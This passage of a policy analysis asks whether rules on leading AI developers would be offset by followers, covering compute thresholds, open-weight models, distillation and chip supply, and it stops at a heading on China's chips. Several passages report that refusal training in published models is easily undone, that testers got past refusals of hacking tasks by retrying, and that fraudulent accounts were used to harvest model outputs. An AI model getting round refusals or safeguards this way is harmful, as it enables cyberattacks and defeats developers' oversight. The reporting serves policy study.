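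Some of the proposed changes to the threshold would not have caught the models he described. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a manageable 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But if the largest run is now at 10²⁷, as Sacks's figure suggests, this threshold would again be at 10²⁶ and would miss most of the year's Claude models. The line suggested in the Transformer essay, just above the best existing models, would miss even more.

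A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would work better for a while. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, regulators would have roughly two more years before developers could reach that capability below the threshold, or about 15 more months if it falls sixfold. Regulators could then lower the threshold again, but each reduction would cover many more models, most of them harmless. Anthropic's plan limits the number of models covered by exempting smaller companies. This spares start-ups and keeps the amount of testing manageable, but it also leaves unmonitored the efficient followers who, on the replacement view, would take over from the leaders.

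## Open-weight models and how far followers depend on leaders

The developers closest behind the American leaders are mostly Chinese, and many of them release open-weight models. A company that has never trained a model can sell access to one of these and so replace a restricted developer, at least up to the level of the best open-weight model. Open release also helps researchers compare open and closed models and estimate how long the leaders' advantage usually lasts. It is much harder to tell how much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders, although the case for slowing only American companies depends on the answer.

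### What a published model puts out of reach

A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch how people use it, ban customers, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the model's parameters. Copies spread to private machines that nobody monitors. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the parameters can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to undo it when DeepSeek's open model V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, because trying again a few times was enough.

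Adapting a published model also takes little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, another Chinese company, trained its open model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning typically takes 1% of the compute used in training, or 5.8 × 10²² FLOP for this model. About 300 of Nvidia's A100 chips could do this in a week at their rated speed. The EU's threshold is roughly 170 times higher, and one low enough to cover such work would also cover much ordinary computing research.

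The best open model therefore sets a floor on the capability available to users. A rule that took every closed model off the market would deprive them only of the difference between the best closed model and the best open one. In April 2026 that difference was just under 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The effect of a pause in training by closed developers would be similarly limited, because open models would keep improving. Once one of them scored above 159.4, the paused companies would no longer determine the highest capability available.

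Open-weight models are already capable enough to do damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each, according to the institute's *Open-weight models* page. No rule on closed developers would stop someone from repeating this. Open models are also cheap to use. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI puts the cost of a long simulated attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

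An open replacement may also be more dangerous than the closed model it replaces, even if it is somewhat less capable. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. A more dangerous replacement would put h, the relative harm of outside training in the earlier harm calculation, above 1.

### How far behind the open models are

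Most estimates give the age of the closed model that the best open model now matches. Epoch AI uses its own index of many skills, while AISI compares only hacking ability. CAISI combines tests of cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two independent analyses use other methods. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) relies on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the programming test WeirdML, looks at 17 benchmarks separately and records how long after a closed model an open one first reached each score.

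| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average on its Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Same index, models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Same | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
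| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

The low figures come mostly from tests whose questions are public. Developers can train for those tests, deliberately or because the questions turn up in their data. The effect is large in CAISI's results for V4 Pro. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% to OpenAI's GPT-5.5's 96%, and on three mathematics contests it came within three points. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%, and on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, 46% to 79%. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report suggest a lag of only two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so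 it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look worst.

The LessWrong post speculates that the gap may be wider still in everyday work, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. However, private tests might exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, which sometimes serve the models badly. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in one private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped closed models score well on it early. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Six to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the general lag, and perhaps a little less for hacking.

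A lag in months can also understate how far ahead the leaders are. Epoch AI's four-month lag in May corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The two figures differ partly because Epoch counts the lag from the first closed model that reached the open model's score, even though that model often scored well above it. It would be more useful for a regulator to know when open models will match today's best closed ones, but nobody can measure that yet. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

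Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave an early indication in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a test with 41 flaws in Chrome's code, the American models took full control of the target in about half the cases and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so an attacker willing to keep trying could already make considerable use of it.

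Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same model. He wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the belief that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Only the two newest American models beat Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, which relies heavily on public tests. Fedasiuk may therefore be right about the model's performance on those tests but too optimistic about China's position at the frontier.

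### Two followers with the same lag

A measured lag gives a rough value for the leader's lead, g, in the delay formula, but not for follower dependence, f. For example, two followers might each reach a new capability six months after the leader, one by copying the leader's model and the other through its own research. If a rule then delays the leader by a year, the copier arrives in month 18, counting from when the leader would otherwise have finished, because it can't start copying until the leader finishes. The independent developer still arrives in month 6. Dependence is 1 for the copier and 0 for the independent developer, even though both had the same measured lag before the rule.

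Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It scored 142.0 on the index. Three months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.2 with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth as much. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability three- to sixfold a year, they would cut it by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 in three months.

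Something else must account for most of the gap. DeepSeek may have trained partly on American models' outputs, used better methods than Anthropic's, or concentrated on skills that the tests reward. The estimate for Claude may also be too high, as McCandlish says outside estimates tend to be. Only the first explanation directly implies that DeepSeek would slow down if the American leaders did.

### Evidence on distillation

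Distillation can involve more than training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes several other ways to use the stronger model. A developer can have it write out its reasoning step by step or remove errors from training data. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning, which helps with tasks that are hard to grade, such as converting a large program to another programming language. Much of this work runs on American computers, so a developer with few chips also saves some of its own compute.

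The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, whose *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese developers that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies that had noticed the same users. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic concluded that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models.

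Anthropic competes with the three companies and used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in showing a large effect. But OpenAI has also reported this kind of activity. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to gain access to American models, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

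By these numbers, MiniMax and Moonshot were heavy users, but DeepSeek was not. CNAS quotes an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the roughly 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But DeepSeek made only about 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than it used to fine-tune R1. It may have collected more without being noticed, or from other companies, and a small amount of well-chosen material can help a lot. Even so, the campaign that Anthropic found could account for only a modest part of DeepSeek's training.

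In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several AI experts replied that he had given no evidence and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's outputs. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) collects these replies.

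Xian's point is good against the claim that most of Kimi K3's knowledge came from Fable 5, but weaker against the claim that Moonshot made some use of Claude models. Fable 5 already appears in yaroslavvb's data from 17 June, so some people had access earlier than Xian suggested. Moonshot could also have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, or trained on answers from older Claude models for months before that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful than Kratsios and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

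By the end of September, OpenAI had blamed Moonshot for large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). OpenAI linked the activity to more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot. In October, The Information cited anonymous sources who said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their newest models, a claim repeated in the Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* noted that nobody had published technical records to support the claim. Moonshot has denied that it develops its models through distillation.

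China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique by which models everywhere learn from one another, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The second point disputes that distillation is wrong more than that Chinese companies do it. How much the companies gain from distillation matters more for measuring their dependence on leaders than whether it is legal or moral.

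In the October reports, parts of which may be exaggerated, Anthropic says that new safeguards cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%, and the anonymous sources say the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI. If so, these companies depend less on any one leader than on the leaders as a group. A slowdown by Anthropic alone would do little to slow them while OpenAI kept releasing better models, so a rule that bound both leaders would do more.

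Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be another sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, and that few answers about serious hacking were available because Anthropic blocks such requests. Moonshot may instead have had little interest in hacking. GLM-5.2 does not fit the theory well, because CAISI found that its hacking ability was comparable to that of a February 2026 model, while its overall ability was comparable only to that of a December 2025 model. If the theory is right about Kimi K3, followers rely least on distillation for the dangerous capabilities that leaders refuse to share, which are the ones regulators care about most.

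### What the followers do for themselves

Chinese developers also do original work. DeepSeek's large gain from reinforcement learning in R1-Zero came from rewarding correct answers, which doesn't require another model's text to imitate. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI had shown that this kind of training could work, which probably encouraged DeepSeek to invest in it, but DeepSeek still had to find its own recipe. Protecting a leader's outputs would not stop followers from learning that a method works.

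The low cost of running some Chinese models is harder to explain by copying, because a model's answers contain little information about how to build an efficient one. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4 Pro. Prices aren't the same as running costs, and CAISI found a smaller advantage when it compared V4 Pro with a cheap OpenAI model. Depending on the test, V4 Pro ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. But at least some of the saving probably comes from DeepSeek's own engineering. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than recent flagship models from Z.ai or DeepSeek, and some of the researchers who defended it pointed to technical innovations in its design.

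Followers also learn from one another. CNAS notes that once one Chinese company has extracted a skill from an American model, others can distil it from that company's open model without using fraudulent accounts. Open models also spread original ideas. If the American leaders slowed down, these companies would lose one source of improvements but would keep learning from one another.

Followers also learn from leaders through published research, hiring and theft. Research papers are available to everyone, so American and Chinese developers benefit from each other's work. CNAS treats industrial espionage as a separate way for China to make up for its shortage of computing power. There is too little public evidence on theft and hiring to say how much either contributes to progress.

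### The range for follower dependence

There is no agreed estimate of how much followers depend on leaders. CNAS is sure that distillation is a serious threat, but it explains that nobody can calculate even how much distillation contributes. A researcher would have to train a Chinese company's model twice under identical conditions, once with the American outputs and once without, which would take the company's own data and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and badly at abstract puzzles, but that could be because programming skill is easier to copy or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into work that customers pay for.

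CNAS therefore argues from how companies behave. It says "it would be a remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market to spend so much on distillation if it were not worthwhile. It also cites a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and notes that China's industry for producing expert training data is weak. This is good evidence that dependence is above zero, but it doesn't show that dependence is close to one, because a company will pay for anything that saves it more than it costs, even something it could manage without.

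As a rough judgement, values for dependence from about 0.2 to 0.8 are defensible. If the leaders have a four-month lead and a rule delays them by a year, a value of 0.2 means the rule postpones a new capability by a little over six months and the follower gets it first. At 0.8, the delay is the full year and the leaders still get there first. With an eight-month lead, even a value of 0.2 gives a delay of more than ten months. Uncertainty about the lead therefore matters almost as much as uncertainty about dependence, and people who trust the private benchmarks have reason to be somewhat more hopeful about rules on the leaders.

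A single value for followers' dependence on leaders is also too simple, because dependence is likely to be low for existing capabilities and higher for new ones. During a pause, followers could keep distilling the models that leaders had already released, so they would slow down very little at first. Once they had caught up, they would have no stronger model to learn from.

### Open-weight developers in law

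The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation duties if they publish the parameters. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. This cutoff relies on compute to identify the dangerous models, but Epoch AI puts several of the strongest open models of 2025 and early 2026 below it, including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 at 4.4 × 10²⁴. These models could keep the exemption even though Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They are even further below the American states' threshold.

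The dispute in Congress over open models is about what a future regulator might do. The FRONTIER Act would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would enforce it. Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the whole bill, thought the greater danger was that this official might do nothing, because the bill would also permanently bar states from acting. The bill's critics worry that its thresholds could be moved, and they fear too much enforcement. Mowshowitz replied that no law can both guarantee everyone the right to publish any model and protect the public against catastrophic ones.

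A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large companies to be able to shut a model down or cut off customers in an emergency, with fines of about $20 million a day. It applies only to models that a company hosts, so it doesn't cover published parameters. This spares open developers a duty they couldn't meet, but it also leaves the models that nobody can switch off without a rule. The White House's voluntary testing framework also leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

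There is a serious case for not restricting open-weight models. AISI worries about misuse but also lists benefits. Hospitals and companies can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers need access to parameters for some kinds of safety work. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, cites defence as another benefit. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke in, and he argues that systems which stopped one attack can stop millions more.

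One critic, Papadatos, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. That seems right for the first months after a new capability becomes public, when attackers can use it immediately and most defenders haven't prepared. It is less persuasive when several open models already have the capability, since withholding another would protect hardly anyone. The case for restricting an open release is therefore strongest for a model that can do something existing open models can't, whatever its training compute.

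### Whether open release will last

Open developers may stop publishing their best models even if no law requires them to. Several companies already withhold the weights of their best models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, a closed model that scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. Google publishes its small Gemma models but sells access to Gemini. Meta, whose Llama models were once the leading open models, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an interface that it controls. China's Alibaba has published some Qwen models but has also offered some of its strongest only through such an interface.

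Since the middle of 2024, the most capable open models have come largely from Chinese companies. In the LessWrong analysis, leaving out every open model from other countries hardly changed the results from that time on. The level of capability that open models offer therefore now depends on decisions by a few companies and one government. In 2026 a column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met large technology companies to discuss restrictions on their best models, including export bans. Chinese legal scholars had also discussed a law that could confine such models to the domestic market or keep them from the public altogether. These were only discussions, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available as an open model in October. But a company that hopes to sell abroad and a government that fears giving away a military advantage could easily disagree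 about whether to release the next model openly.

If the Chinese models disappeared, the US might partly replace them. Mowshowitz writes that the administration considered banning them and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met several developers to discuss how American open models could catch up. According to the Business Standard column, Mistral, the leading European developer, had lost a lot of ground.

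If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, the capability available to everyone outside China would rise more slowly, and rules on American closed developers would then keep more capability from them. Chinese companies might also slow a little, because they could no longer learn so easily from one another's models. Models already published would remain available. A Chinese developer that didn't release its best model would still have the capability itself, as long as it had enough chips to train the next one.

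## Who could supply the computing power for a displaced training run

A developer that takes over a cancelled training run needs chips for it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only a tiny fraction of the world's AI chips, so another developer might be able to replace the leaders even though American companies own most of those chips. Stopping a run also frees the chips it would have used, and their owner may rent them to somebody else.

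### Who owns the chips and who uses them

AI chips differ so much in speed that researchers count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running in data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

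Using public data on more than 500 systems, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found in the spring of 2025 that about 75% of their performance was in the United States and 15% in China. Newer figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, put the US share of computing power added since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including Chinese chips. The methods differ, so China's share may not have fallen by a third. In both counts, all other countries together have less than a fifth.

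Estimates for China also depend on what they include. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds both, and arrives at 2.8 million, about an eighth of the world total:

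| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

A separate calculation, based on how much computing power Chinese models need, gave almost the same total. ChinaTalk still claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they smuggle or rent.

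Ownership by company is even more concentrated than ownership by country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculates. Google alone had about a quarter. These companies rent out much of what they own, and OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately:

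| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the leading laboratories used about 6.1 million chips, probably less than half of those running. The rest are used to recommend videos and advertisements, serve open-weight models and train smaller developers' models, among other things. There are therefore plenty of chips outside the leading laboratories that could perform a displaced run, but most are already in use, and a new user would have to outbid the current one.

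### What a run at the legal line costs

Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes:

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days, which costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period takes a tenth of the chips and money.

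The assumed speed is reasonable. It is about a fifth of the H100's peak for 8-bit arithmetic and about 40% of its peak for the more precise 16-bit arithmetic that many developers use in training. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from one another and sometimes fail. A developer that reached only 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip would pay a third more.

The price is somewhat out of date. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 390,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. It therefore paid between $1.70 and $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, depending on how the growth was spread over the year. Epoch AI reports that rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, which would raise a $2 price to $2.60 and the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations to $180 million. A customer in a hurry may pay far more.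 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, and all of the neighbouring Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, an H100-equivalent costs at most $5.70 an hour, and the same run would cost about $400 million.

There appears to be no published count of the organisations that could pay for such runs. The last column below is a rough guess from the holdings above, and it ignores whether they have engineers who could do the work:

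| Size of run | H100s for 90 days | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.60 an hour | Organisations that could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | $14 million | $18 million | Several hundred |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | $140 million | $180 million | 20 to 40 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion | About 10 |

The middle row includes the five big owners, plus OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave. In China, Huawei has enough chips at one site, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance almost certainly have enough in total, which brings the count to thirteen. The others would be smaller cloud companies, rich governments and start-ups with wealthy investors. A run of 10²⁵ costs less than many AI start-ups raise in a single funding round. A run of 10²⁷, the size Sacks gives for the leading models, would need slightly more than all of Colossus 1 for three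 months.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development computing power for experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that had to find its own training recipe in the same way would pay more than twice the figures in the table, not counting salaries and data. Copying a leading developer's recipe could avoid much of the extra cost.

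Many of the organisations able to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations would be subject to the rules themselves. Microsoft or Amazon, for example, would have the same duties under the state laws as the developer it replaced. The developers outside the rules that matter at this size are governments and foreign companies that serve only their own markets. Well-funded companies with little revenue are also partly outside the rules. Below 10²⁶, where the state laws don't apply, there are hundreds of possible replacements.

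### A single run and a research programme

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had enough chips to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days, at the speed assumed above. Yet the company says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Nearly all of its computing power must therefore have gone to other uses, mainly serving customers and running experiments.

OpenAI has disclosed that it split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and R&D. Half of its year-end capacity was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 27 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Renting that much for a year at $2 an hour per H100-equivalent would cost about $15 billion, more than a hundred times the price of one run at the legal threshold.

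Very few outsiders could put together a research programme of that size. It would take almost a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to all of China, including chips rented abroad. The six largest Chinese developers also earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by Epoch AI's estimate, although Alibaba and Tencent could pay for chips with money from their other businesses.

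Other developers would therefore find it much harder to replace the work restrained by a rule that applies to total research compute than by one that applies to single training runs. The existing laws apply to single runs, while California's proposed cap on automated research and the limits suggested by Lifland and colleagues apply to research compute. If a rule made OpenAI cancel one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a dozen or more companies could do a run of the same size within months, but nobody outside the US could soon match the number of experiments lost if OpenAI had to stop half its research.

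An outside developer may not need to match the leader's research, though, if it can copy the results. DeepSeek stayed within several months of the frontier with a small fraction of OpenAI's chips. So the difficulty of obtaining research compute makes a rule more effective mostly at the frontier, where there are no results to copy yet.

A country can also choose to concentrate its computing power in fewer projects. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that how much compute goes to a single project matters most, and that national totals mean little when many companies share the chips. By its estimates, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled its chips better than the US did, it could catch up or even lead.

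China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents exceed the 1.7 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Pooling them would mean taking chips from companies that use them to serve customers, and combining hardware from Nvidia, Huawei and about a dozen other makers. More than a third of the chips are in other countries. If the Chinese government badly wanted one leading project, it could probably assemble a large part of this hardware, but there is little reason to expect it to do so merely because an American company cancelled a run.

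### Where the freed chips go

A company that stops a training run still has the chips, or a contract to pay for them. Idle chips earn nothing and lose value as faster ones appear, so the company will look for another use for them.

A developer barred from a large training run can rent out its chips. In 2026, SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. No rule forced it to, but the deal shows that one frontier developer can rent another enough chips for nine runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX has since rented capacity to Google too. If a rule had stopped training at SpaceX alone, much of its computing power would have gone to its competitors.

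Renting can also increase replacement in a way that the leakage formula leaves out. In the formula, outside developers expand because the price of what they sell rises. If restricted companies rent out their chips, the outsiders' costs also fall, so leakage is higher than the formula gives.

The size of this effect depends on how much training the rule stops. Cancelling one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would free about 0.2% of the chips in operation for three months, which would hardly change rental prices. A rule that halted all research and development at the five leading laboratories would free about 3 million H100-equivalents, assuming the other four divide their compute evenly, as OpenAI does. That is between a fifth and a quarter of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If all of it reached the rental market, outside developers could rent computing power on a scale they had never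 been able to afford. The concentration of chips at the restrained companies therefore limits displacement under a rule on research compute only as long as those companies keep the chips.

For now, developers restrained by a threshold would probably use the freed chips to serve more people, because they have customers waiting. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it had to sign up new suppliers of computing power to keep pace. This is the least worrying outcome for a regulator who wants to slow training. More capacity for existing models makes them cheaper or better to use, which takes business from outside developers and gives them less reason to train replacements. However, the extra income can pay for a larger run once the restriction ends.

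The third use is more research. A cap on the size of a run still lets the owner do many runs just below it, or use the chips for experiments with new training methods. OpenAI's research compute alone could support dozens of such runs. The experiments may produce better algorithms, which would reduce the compute needed for the next model. A rule that stops the largest run could therefore speed up the progress that makes its threshold obsolete, unless it also limits research.

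### How fast outside developers could expand

An outside developer that wants its own data centre has to wait for it to be built. At Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building started operating in June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) finds that buildings there take about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. At that pace, a training rule that lasted only a year would end before a data centre begun in response to it had opened.

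Power is a smaller obstacle to one run than to a whole programme. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 35 megawatts. At Horinger, where the chips are less efficient, it would need nearly 70. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period needs ten times as much power, and few places have that much to spare at short notice.

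Chips are scarce as well. Nvidia said its cloud chips were sold out in the quarter ending in October 2025, CIO Dive reported. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Nvidia then had orders worth $500 billion for its two newest generations of chips, and by March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected to sell at least $1 trillion of them. When factories are this busy, making more chips for one customer means making fewer for another. IFP explains that Nvidia's older chips for China compete with its newer ones for the same memory, silicon and packaging. In such a market, outside developers can expand only as fast as they can outbid the leaders for new chips.

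The supply of AI chips has grown enormously, however. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter, more than OpenAI's entire capacity nine months earlier. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year. A training run at a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs a smaller share of the world's chips every year, whoever owns them.

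The leaders have been taking a growing share of this supply. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's computing power and these growth rates continued, their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. This is only an illustration, and its author doubts that spending can rise so quickly for long. If their share did grow nearly that fast, outsiders would find it harder to match a leader's research programme, even as a single training run at the legal threshold became easier for them.

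Cloud rental avoids the wait for construction. By late 2025, CoreWeave took only weeks after receiving new hardware to start earning money from it, down from about three months. A developer that rents chips already in service can start even sooner, but 32,000 of them are hard to find together when most are under contract. Outside supply therefore responds slowly when the market is tight and the rule frees few chips, but quickly when a large pause leaves cloud companies with capacity to sell. If a developer can find only scattered chips, it could train across many small sites, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes is feasible but increasingly inefficient for the largest runs.

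Renting also lets Chinese developers use chips they could not import. In April 2026 American export controls generally allowed such rentals, with limits on who could rent the chips and for what purpose, as Epoch AI explained. ChinaTalk thinks most of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia and that Chinese companies probably can't use them for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. This seems doubtful, because if all the chips for a run are in one Malaysian data centre, they exchange data with one another and need only a modest connection to the engineers in China. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad could be a greater obstacle.

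### China's own chips

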